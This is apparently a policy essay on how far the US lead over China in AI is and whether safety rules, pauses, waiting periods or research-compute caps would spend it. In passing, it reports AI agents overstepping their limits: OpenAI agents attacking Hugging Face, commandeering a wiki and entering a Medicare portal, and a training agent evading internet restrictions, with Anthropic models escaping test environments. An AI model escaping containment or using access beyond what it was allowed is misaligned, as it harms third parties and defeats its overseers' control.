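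The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic's greed is handing the AI race to China* describes an ordinary industrial contest, in which success depends less on the models than on what Americans produce with them. It criticises Anthropic for keeping its models closed and charging by use, but no safety rule requires either. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* argues that regulation will reserve the best models for a few favoured corporations. That would damage deployment, which is a reason to oppose licensing or restricted access, but it has little bearing on laws that only require companies to publish and report.

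Trump's view is harder to determine. He talks as though victory will be final, but he dismisses the extreme risks. These positions are compatible if he expects AI to be immensely powerful and easy to control. His administration's use of the word "superintelligence" doesn't clarify his view, because that is now its preferred term for AI in general.

A close race alone does not make every month matter. In an ordinary industry, a company whose product arrives a month late usually loses about a month of sales, perhaps more if customers are slow to switch. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander treats a technological singularity, in which AI produces millennia's worth of advances in a few years, as an exception. He is sceptical that one will happen while compute remains the bottleneck.

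Even with recursive self-improvement, a small lead may not decide the race. A reader of Krishnan's essay pointed out that a country a few months behind could still overtake the leader if its systems improved at a faster rate. To prevent this, the leader would have to shut its rivals out, for instance by getting rich and buying up the world's supply of advanced chips. So anyone who says that a month's delay could lose everything is assuming a close race, a fast takeoff and some way for the winner to keep others from catching up. Anyone who says this about the laws now in force is also assuming that they cause a delay of close to a month.

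### Safety rules and chip sales

Alexander accuses some opponents of safety rules of inconsistency because they also want to sell advanced chips to China. Krishnan concedes this and calls it motivated reasoning. He notes that Liang has named access to chips as DeepSeek's biggest obstacle. On Alexander's figures, chip sales could reduce the ratio of US to Chinese compute from newly added chips from about 30 to 1.7. If the ratio for all installed chips eventually shifted in the same proportion, the US would lose 15 to 30 months of its lead by Alexander's conversion, compared with 3 to 6 days from safety rules.

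This charge applies only partly to the Trump administration. *美财长大放厥词* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), reports that the administration restricts exports of the most advanced chips but has made a rare exception for Nvidia's H200. Supporters of such sales say that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware and deprive China's own chipmakers of customers. Someone who wants American technology to dominate world markets can accept that argument and oppose safety rules without contradiction, but selling China its scarcest input makes very little sense if a few months could decide the race.

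The inconsistency Alexander points out is a reason to doubt the motives of people who hold both positions, but a rule could still slow America down even if its loudest critics are insincere. Krishnan thinks chip embargoes are "probably good", even though they help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, so his objections to safety rules have to be answered separately.

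## The case for spending part of the lead on safety

Alexander and Krishnan disagree about whether modest rules delay American companies by days or months. Since September 2026, several writers have argued for deliberately delaying them by months. They see the lead as time the United States can use. If the country is eight months ahead, its companies can take up to eight months longer over their next models without finishing behind China, and use the time to find out why models misbehave and to protect the weights from spies. These writers disagree about how long the lead is, how much time safety work requires, and what to do if the lead is too short.

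### Amodei's limit

In January 2026, Amodei still thought that slowing down was impossible because autocracies would press on if democracies held back (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). By September 12, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, AI's growing role in AI research and the attacks by OpenAI's escaped agents had changed his mind. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet" and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

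Amodei still worries about China, so he would limit how far to slow down. He writes that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian states, chiefly China (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If a slowdown went further, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead and take the risks that American companies are trying to avoid. If those projects avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

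He also wants to raise the limit. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers in other countries. He wants to stop unauthorized distillation and tighten security at the AI companies as well. All of these measures would make it harder for China to catch up, so American companies could take more time before China passed them.

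Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies spent it on alignment. He thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. A year or two is about the size of the lead that Alexander infers from compute. But if the lead is only six months, a one-year delay would put the US behind unless something also held China back by at least six months. Amodei's plan therefore relies heavily on chip controls, an agreement with China, or the lead being longer than many people think.

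The plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. This takes little time and lets outsiders check whether a company is keeping its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The US would spend its lead on this step. Leicht and Singer warn that the agreement would remove little of the risk if one major developer stayed out, and that antitrust law might prevent the companies from coordinating without the government's help. The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. If China slowed too, the size of the US lead would no longer limit the slowdown.

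*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for American legislation. Three of them, risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, mostly add costs of the kind Alexander estimated. The other two could use up the lead. One is the waiting period, which an agency could extend "substantially" beyond the initial 60 to 90 days. The other would let the government block the training or deployment of models whose abilities pass certain thresholds before safety has caught up. Neither has a fixed length, so an agency that wanted to stay within Amodei's limit would have to keep estimating the lead and adjust the rules as it changed.

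Amodei's November essay deals with China only briefly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei as saying that the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills in Congress. Mowshowitz agrees with him about China but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

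If the lead sets the limit, someone also has to decide what the lead is in. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but points out that one country might be ahead in cyberattacks and the other in robotics. He thinks a gap matters if it lets one side do something the other cannot defend against. This test would make the limit easier to apply in one respect, since an agency could watch a few dangerous abilities instead of a general ranking. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of treating AI as hard to control when discussing safety and as an obedient weapon when discussing China. That is a little unfair, because Amodei's passage on China mentions both dangers.

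### Compute that can rebuild a lead

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, assumes that slowing down would be good for safety and asks whether it would be safe for the country. Parrack concludes that it probably would be, assuming that companies keep deploying AI while their research slows. In his view, the US advantage lies in its lead of several years in compute rather than its lead of a few months in research, and slowing down would not give up the compute lead.

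Parrack puts total US compute at about nine times China's. As AI takes over more of the work of AI research, a company with more chips can run more copies of its model as researchers and give them more experiments to run side by side. Doubling the chips does not double the speed of research, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally good models. That is close to a square-root rule, under which a company needs four times the compute to work twice as fast.

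So the US could spend some of its lead on safety and then hold its position without racing flat out. If *L* is the lead at the start and *v* is the speed of American research as a multiple of China's, then after *t* months

lead = *L* + (*v* − 1) × *t*

counted in months of Chinese progress. The following table starts from a lead of six months and extends Parrack's figure of 1.9 to other amounts of compute.

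| Research compute the US company uses, as a share of its full amount | Research speed (China = 1) | Lead after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9 | 17 months |
| 57% (twice the Chinese company's) | 1.4 | 11 months |
| 29% (the same as the Chinese company's) | 1.0 | 6 months |
| 16% | 0.75 | 3 months |
| 7% | 0.5 | None |

If these numbers are right, an American company could move more than two-thirds of its research compute from making models more capable to safety and security without losing any of its lead over China. Parrack suggests that the US might set its research spending at twice China's, which would let it keep extending its lead while slowing down.

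The first row looks doubtful, though. If American companies at full speed gained eleven months on China every year, they would soon be years ahead, yet Parrack puts the research lead at a few months. Compute may have begun to matter this much only recently, because AI has only recently become good at research. Or Chinese companies may keep catching up by copying. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can distil American models or steal weights and algorithms, and he cites earlier RAND research to argue that the companies are not on course to keep out a determined state. If copying is the explanation, the US would lose less of its lead by slowing down than the table implies, because China would have less to copy. But the extra compute would also rebuild the lead more slowly than the table implies, at least until security improved, which is a good reason to spend the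 first months of any slowdown on security.

Compute also runs the finished models. With equally good AI on both sides, nine times the compute means roughly nine times as many AI workers in the economy and the armed forces. Parrack pictures several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker, with plenty left over for other work. The ratio rises if China concentrates on research. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the US has nine. If China spends half a unit on research and American companies together spend the same, China has half a unit left for deployment and the US has 8.5, or 17 times as much. (If four American companies each spent half a unit, the ratio would be 14.)

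RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had already described the American advantage as the capacity to deploy AI broadly and try more approaches. Parrack adds that this advantage can survive a slowdown in research. His argument is strongest if the race is about deployment. Having nine times as many AI workers would help the US less if China's were much more capable.

He also suggests that pacing might lose no time, just as a runner who starts too fast can lose a long race. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Its agents took over a German software wiki as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare portal in Australia, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of its agents' misbehaviour. This is decent evidence that haste causes setbacks. But OpenAI's American rivals did not lose that time, and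 it is hard to know how many of these failures slower work would have prevented.

### Three ways the compute argument could fail

Parrack considers three objections, and the first is that China might pool its compute while the US cannot. "National compute totals are not what matter; concentrated capabilities are," according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. Parrack's own figures show why this could be a problem. The US has nine times as much compute as China, but its leading company has only 3.5 times as much as a Chinese rival. If that rival holds a fifth of China's compute, the American company has 70 percent as much as all of China, so a Chinese project that pooled every chip in the country would have more compute than the American company.

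Gathering every chip is an extreme case, because China would have to switch off AI in its factories, phones and government offices. A project with half the chips would be smaller than the American company in this example. Pooling also becomes less useful as training runs grow. CSIS judged that China had enough chips to match the 100,000 that xAI was using in Memphis, and possibly enough for clusters of 300,000 to 500,000, but it expected a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030. The US could respond by pooling too, though its companies compete fiercely and would need the government to arrange it. On the whole, this objection weakens Parrack's claim about research speed more than his claim about deployment, because China can't use the chips in a central project elsewhere.

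The second objection, that export controls might fail, is more serious. If the compute ratio fell from 9 to 3 and the gap between the leading companies shrank in proportion, the American company would have about 1.2 times the compute of its Chinese rival. By the square-root rule, its research would be less than 10 percent faster, so it could spare very little compute for safety without losing ground. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) expected the gap in AI ability to widen as export controls took hold, because more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better and more efficient models. If the controls failed, this process would help China too.

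The longer the US slows down, the more likely the controls are to fail. *Why America Wins*, an earlier forecast by AI Futures Project, predicted that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would still be behind in 2027 and 2028, because only the Dutch company ASML has managed to build the machines that make the most advanced chips. It also predicted that China would still rely on some smuggled chips in those years, so American enforcement matters a great deal. A slowdown of a few months gives SMIC little time to catch up, but ten years might well be enough. Washington can also give up the advantage much sooner by allowing chip sales to China.

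Third, the US might lose its lead by overestimating it, for instance if a Chinese company was keeping its best model secret. If the US believes it has eight months, spends seven of them on safety, and turns out to have had only four, it finishes three months behind. On Parrack's account it could recover, because a country that researches 1.9 times as fast makes up three months in a little over three months. But the 1.9 figure assumes equally good models, and China's would by then be better. If AI was improving very quickly, the US also might not get the time it needed to catch up. Setting American research compute at twice China's, as Parrack suggests, would leave a margin for mistakes, provided that American intelligence had a good idea of how much compute China was using for research.

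### Years of work and months of lead

*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written on behalf of the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown", far longer than the American lead would allow even if managed well. Lifland doubts that researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI does much of the safety research. If the work takes eight years and the lead is six months, using the whole lead would cover a sixteenth of the work.

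Amodei and Lifland may disagree more about how much risk to accept than about how fast safety research moves. An extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei says, and still leave it much too high for Lifland, for example if it fell from 20 percent to 5 percent. But Amodei also writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland takes him to mean that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. They do disagree on that point. Nobody has ever aligned a superintelligence, so no track record can settle the question, and the failures of 2026 are a reason to distrust short estimates of how long it would take.

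Lifland wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious. He thinks the US should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, for which the group points to two detailed proposals, Plan A and Plan S. If talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, he thinks the US should move to Plan B, which means resuming "as slowly as possible without losing to China" while looking for ways to slow China down.

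Plan B is close to what Amodei already recommends. In both, the US can slow down only as much as its lead allows, and it tries to hold China back to extend that lead. But Lifland would start Plan B with less of the lead left. If the lead is six months and the US pauses for three before it gives up on talks, Plan B starts with three months. The AI Futures Project accepts this loss because it thinks Plan B is likely to end badly anyway, at least compared with a deal. Someone who thinks six months of careful work might be enough would see the pause as losing half the time available for that work.

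The two also disagree about how to enforce a slowdown. Lifland prefers capping research compute to Amodei's idea of blocking models that cross a threshold before safety has caught up. A cap makes it easier to protect the US lead, because the government can estimate roughly how much it slows development and loosen it if China gets too close. A block that ends only when a model is safe could last a week or several years, so it is a poor fit for Amodei's own limit. It would be the better rule if safety mattered more than the lead.

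### Whether Anthropic should go first

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds Amodei's offer almost laughably small. He compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h in thick fog. After the September essay, he described Amodei as proposing to slow to 50 when the driver needed to stop. After the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models lie between the start of full recursive self-improvement and the point of no return. Waiting 14 days for each would gain the company 84 days. Even that is a generous estimate, because it assumes no progress during the waits.

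He is angrier that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait of 60 to 90 days unless its competitors do the same. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. The race with China is a weak defence for Amodei here, because a 90-day wait by Anthropic alone would shrink the US lead by at most the gap between the best US company and the second best. A better defence is Amodei's claim that a company has more influence over the rest of the industry when it is ahead, although he grants that it keeps some influence when it is behind.

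A company that stops alone also delays dangerous AI very little, though, because its rivals would carry on, and this weakens Häggström's case. The position he supports, "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", depends mostly on raising awareness. The hope is that a leading company would alarm the public and governments more than any essay could if it shut down its research for fear of the consequences. Alexander has written against the idea, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have defended it. If it worked and the government stopped the whole industry, the US would start using up its lead, and Amodei's limit would apply after all.

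### Spending the same month twice

One month of delay can serve several purposes at once. Security staff can protect a model's weights while other researchers study its behaviour, and a pause intended as a signal to China also gives safety researchers time to work. But once the US has used that month, it no longer has it as part of its military lead and can't offer it in negotiations.

Amodei is not entirely clear about how much of its lead the US should use. Taken literally, his limit would allow the US to use all of it and arrive level with China. Yet he also writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, and his company, Anthropic, describes the present task in its scenarios for 2028 as "largely to avoid squandering our advantage". The US can slow down and still keep its lead only if it uses less than all of it, or if chip controls and security add months as fast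 as the slowdown uses them. With a six-month lead, a president who wanted to arrive at least three months ahead of China would have at most three months for safety.

Parrack avoids much of this difficulty by measuring the lead in chips instead of months. Suppose again that the US has nine units of compute and China has one, half of which goes to research. The US could spend one unit on research, twice as much as China, and two on safety, and still have six for deployment, twelve times China's half unit. Two units of compute will run many safety experiments, but they can't replace time entirely. They won't make a legislature decide faster, and they may not help much if progress in alignment depends on a few good ideas. The US can do a lot of safety work and stay ahead if that work mainly needs compute. If it mainly needs years, the US compute advantage helps keep China behind during those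 years, but only while export controls hold.

### Does a first move help to get a deal?

Lifland's plan depends on China responding to an American pause. The reaction to Amodei's September essay gives some support to the idea that words alone would not persuade China. Stan reports that Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, objected that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. A company that asks its government to cut off a competitor's chips is bound to look self-interested, whatever its motives. A pause would be harder to dismiss as self-interested, because the US would be giving up something it values.

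Bessent argued the opposite, that China talks because it is behind. This suggests that the US should keep its lead and its export controls until it has an agreement. Amodei takes this approach, and he could cite a modest success. In September the White House and Beijing set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the US did not have to pause to get it. But a hotline doesn't slow either side's AI development, so it is weak evidence about whether China would agree to slow down.

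A large lead can also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought the US was about to gain a lasting advantage. On this argument, widening the lead to buy time for safety could provoke the kind of conflict the lead is supposed to prevent. An American pause would presumably make Beijing less afraid of being shut out for good, but strict chip controls during the pause would counteract this.

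A small first move that is easy to reverse would probably help, such as a pause of a few weeks with a public offer to extend it if China joins. If it failed, the US would have used up only a small part of its lead. But Beijing would have to believe the pause was real, and American companies could keep training in secret or rename the work. Leicht and Singer call the science of verifying such commitments "nascent". Amodei's embedded evaluators might convince other American companies that a rival had stopped, but China has little reason to trust evaluators whom American companies invited in.

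## How much particular rules would delay US companies

Nobody has measured how long a waiting period or a research compute cap would delay AI, because no government has imposed either. The available numbers are forecasts, and most come from the AI Futures Project, which built the takeoff model that Gould and Bostock used. In November and December 2026, the group published estimates for several measures, with delays ranging from a few days to about a year.

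| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pre-training run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
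| 15 percent research compute cap | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", when AI-driven research makes progress extremely fast |

The figures for the postponed run and the waiting periods are Lifland's medians. The figure for the cap is a rough estimate from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). The postponed run would delay companies about as little as the 2025 state laws, which Alexander estimates set them back 3 to 6 days.

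### From a rule to a length of time

The AI Futures model tracks a company's training compute and its software efficiency, which is how much ability the company gets from each unit of compute. It multiplies the two to represent the ability of the company's best AI, and treats a milestone such as full automation of AI research as a certain level of the result. Researchers raise software efficiency by testing ideas, which takes chips, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. But as AI gets better, it writes more of the code and chooses experiments better, which speeds up the search.

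A rule changes one of these inputs. A research compute cap leaves fewer chips for experiments, training and AI researchers. Under a waiting period, the company keeps the same number of chips but has to do its research with an older model. Forecasters estimate the delay by simulating the same company with and without the rule and comparing when it reaches a milestone. They repeat this with many values for the uncertain inputs and take the median delay.

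Some of those inputs are little better than guesses. Nobody knows exactly how fast software efficiency is improving now, and the group estimated how much research depends on experiments by polling AI researchers. Lifland warns that his medians come from "wide distributions". For example, a simulated tenfold cut in research compute makes progress about six times slower in the median run, but between 3.5 and 8 times slower across 80 percent of the runs.

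The results also depend on the model's design. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant in which AI is slow to learn whether a good test result will be useful in practice. That one change moves the automation of nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029, a shift of 20 months, which is longer than any delay in the table. The delays should vary less than the dates because each compares two simulations with the same assumptions, but they still depend on how much AI speeds up research. IFP, the think tank whose chip projections Alexander cites, considers it possible that fully automated research would only maintain the current rate of progress. In that case, a waiting period would cause almost no delay.

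The AI Futures Project openly wants AI to slow down. When it published *How to pace the US frontier* in August, some of its staff still thought that aggressive pacing then would do about as much harm as good. By November 10, in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland wanted companies to begin "as soon as possible". It is hard to say which way this preference would bias the group's estimates of delay, since a long delay makes a rule more attractive to people who fear AI but alarms those who fear China. The group's expectation of a fast takeoff is a more obvious source of error, because it raises the estimates for waiting periods.

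### One training run, six weeks late

The six-week delay seems to set Anthropic back only two or three days because the company postponed only the pre-training of its next model. That model will be late, but work on later ones has hardly stopped. Researchers can still test algorithms with help from existing models and improve those models through later stages of training. When the new run starts in January, it will benefit from whatever they have learned since November and from any chips that have arrived in the meantime.

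Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. A good reason to agree is that the model behind the estimate applies each new algorithm to all the compute a company has ever used for training, as if its existing AI models improved automatically. Companies have to train an AI model to benefit from a better algorithm, and Anthropic has put off doing so.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the same six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei and Lifland can both be right. Anthropic may lose customers if it goes six weeks without a product it would otherwise have had, but Lifland is estimating how much later AI becomes dangerous.

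### Why a waiting period repeats

A waiting period recurs with every new model, unlike a one-time postponement of a training run. Suppose a new model lets a company do research 1.5 times as fast as the old one, and the next model needs six months of work at the old speed. If researchers can use the new model from the first day, they finish in four months. If they must wait 60 days to use it, they complete a third of the work in those two months at the old speed. The remaining two-thirds takes another two months and 20 days with the new model, so the 60-day wait delays the next model by 20 days.

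If *w* is the length of the wait, and research goes *m* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, then

delay per model = *w* × (1 − 1 ÷ *m*)

The company loses this much again with each generation. If it improves its models in many small steps, the losses add up to roughly

total delay = *w* × ln(total speed-up)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the total speed-up is how much faster research goes at the end of the period than at the start. This is an approximation that works best when the wait is short.

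| Total speed-up of research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| 1.5 times | 6 days | 24 days | 36 days |
| 3 times | 15 days | 66 days | 99 days |
| 6 times | 25 days | 108 days | 161 days |

Lifland's medians are consistent with this. They correspond to research that is two to three times as fast by the time AI has taken it over completely, and five to seven times as fast by the time AI can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock's 126-day delay to superintelligence under a 60-day wait corresponds to a speed-up of about eight times. Anyone who expects a smaller speed-up should expect a shorter delay. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage, since people who doubt that takeoff will be fast have little reason to object to the rule. It is less reassuring for anyone worried about China, because the rule would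 cause the longest delay if takeoff is fast, which is when a few months could decide the race.

The estimates also assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland admits is generous. Amodei's proposal covers only new models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid the wait entirely by improving its models in steps too small to qualify.

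SB 27, the California bill, closes that gap by counting from the last time a developer changed a model's weights. During the wait, the developer may train the model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but may not use it for frontier research. However, the bill leaves another gap because it exempts models trained with less than 10^25 operations. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says a newly trained small model can probably already beat the older, larger models that would be available under a wait of several months. Companies could then do their research with small new models and lose very little time.

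### What a research compute cap does

Enforcing a cap requires knowing what a company uses its chips for. Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job on its chips and how long it ran. The company would then sort the jobs by whether they make models more capable. Safety research would count toward the cap if it also had that effect. The company would publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them. Lifland argues that nearly every other rule, including a waiting period, needs such accounts too, because a company could otherwise obey the rule on most of its chips and break it on the rest.

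In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on making models more capable and 19 percent on serving customers. Capping the share spent on making models more capable at 15 percent would force the company to move about three-quarters of that compute to other uses, mainly serving customers and safety research. The 64 percent is only an illustration, and a company that started with a smaller share would have to move less.

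A simple formula gives an idea of how much this would slow the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A cap that cut research compute from 64 to 15 percent of a company's total would slow its research to 52 percent of its previous speed, if the amount of labour stayed the same. The company would lose almost six months in the first year. The loss would probably be larger, because AI systems that do research run on the same chips, so the cap would also reduce labour.

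The loss need not keep growing at this rate, because the company keeps buying chips. If its total compute grows by 180 percent a year, as in ronbodkin's variant, its research compute returns to the old level after about 17 months. From then on, its research compute stays 17 months behind where it would otherwise have been. If progress simply follows research compute, the delay therefore levels off at 17 months. Given these figures, Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year looks reasonable, at least for a milestone a year or two away.

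Limiting compute growth would delay companies more. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. If software cannot improve itself in a runaway process, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. IFP puts the doubling time for software engineering tasks at roughly seven months. At half the growth rate, each doubling would take about 14 months, so a company under the limit would fall about seven months further behind with each doubling while the limit lasted.

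A law requiring a minimum amount of safety compute might not delay American models at all if companies took the extra chips from those serving customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving chips from customers to safety doesn't change when any new capability arrives. Doing so early on also cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent, depending on the risk assumed at full speed.

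The AI Futures Project's August proposal would protect both uses. It suggested reserving 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research with published results, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. The group also noted a weakness: any fixed share adds most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak. A waiting period delays progress more in the later stages. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) slightly favors a cap over a waiting period but would combine the two, as SB 27 does.

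A cap would probably achieve less than the simulations suggest. SB 27's cap would start on April 1, 2027, and the bill does not yet set the percentage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts his median for full automation of AI research at May 2027. If it happens then, the cap will have been in force for only about a month. The bill requires no independent check of the compute accounts until October 2028, and startups outside the cap could do research for the big developers. Lifland and colleagues support the bill but call a delay of "a year or so" quite optimistic.

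Auditing has limits too. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on the proposal's own website, argues that strong auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company under a 15 percent cap could secretly use 21 percent, and the eventual delay would shrink from 17 months to about 13.

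### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its frontier work twice in 2026. On August 7, it said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and that it was pausing some work and slowing Astra down (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both Astra and its own agents' July attack on the AI company Hugging Face as reasons for stronger safeguards. Axios reported that month that, for two weeks, the company would stop some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

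The September pause covered more. On September 20 an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and using them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT and the service for developers kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI's November report, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1.

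The two pauses add up to about 25 days, so the pauses themselves would have delayed OpenAI by less than a month even if they had stopped all its research. In August it stopped only some reinforcement learning, so the actual delay was probably shorter. But 北京商报 reports that OpenAI would not restart the run in which the agent escaped and would begin a new one with more alignment work. OpenAI therefore also lost that run's progress, which could have been days or months of training.

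OpenAI did not obviously fall behind afterwards. In November its GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 percent, against 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). A company that had fallen far behind would be unlikely to get such scores. But the scores can't show whether OpenAI lost two or three weeks, because the leading companies often overtake one another with a new release.

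Anthropic is also an imperfect benchmark for measuring any delay at OpenAI, because it had slowed some of its own work that summer. 北京商报 reports that after Anthropic's models escaped from outside test environments, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze part of its reinforcement learning setup and paused non-essential training. So both companies might have lost time even if the gap between them had stayed the same.

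Anthropic's postponed run is a smaller interruption than OpenAI's September pause in one respect, because research and evaluation continue. But the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). That could set Anthropic back more than the delay. If those employees made up 5 percent of its research labour, the formula Tadepalli uses implies that software progress would slow by about 3 percent. Anthropic would then lose ten days for each year they stayed away, compared with Lifland's figure of two or three days for the late run.

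Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the six weeks is lost time for Anthropic. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pre-training one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a sham pause. Outsiders won't be able to judge the run's effect on Anthropic's standing until the new model comes out and they can compare it with its rivals.

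The delay from a short pause may also shrink by the time AI reaches a dangerous level. felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a pause that ends before the critical period may not add any time during that period and could even reduce it. A company's chips keep arriving while it waits, so it can resume with more compute and recover some of the lost time. An early pause is therefore a poor way to gain time for safety, but losing a few weeks in 2026 may also set a company back by less than that at the end of the race.

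## How far ahead the United States is

In late 2026 the best American models were probably about eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones, although any estimate from five to eleven months is easy to defend. The United States also had about nine times as much compute, which should be worth a lead of a year and a half by the usual conversion. The 2025 state laws might cause a delay of a few days, which is small next to almost any estimate of the lead, while a delay of a year would exceed most estimates. The size of the lead matters a great deal for measures in between, such as a 60-day waiting period.

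### Estimates in months

From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into a single index. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind.

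Estimates of the US lead diverged after the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the top American models in front-end coding tests, after American officials had taken comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month lead. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks and cited Ryan Fedasiuk of AEI, who argued that China had caught up. Kimi K3 came 7 days after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, so anyone who considers the three models equal would get a similar gap of one to five weeks.

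The best American models were ahead of Kimi K3 in at least one area, cyberattacks. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best American models used about 20 of them to run code of their own choosing, while Kimi K3 could not do so with any. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so the tests compared ability rather than willingness to attack.

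In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary score for Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index. The score fell between those of two OpenAI models that had come out 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier.

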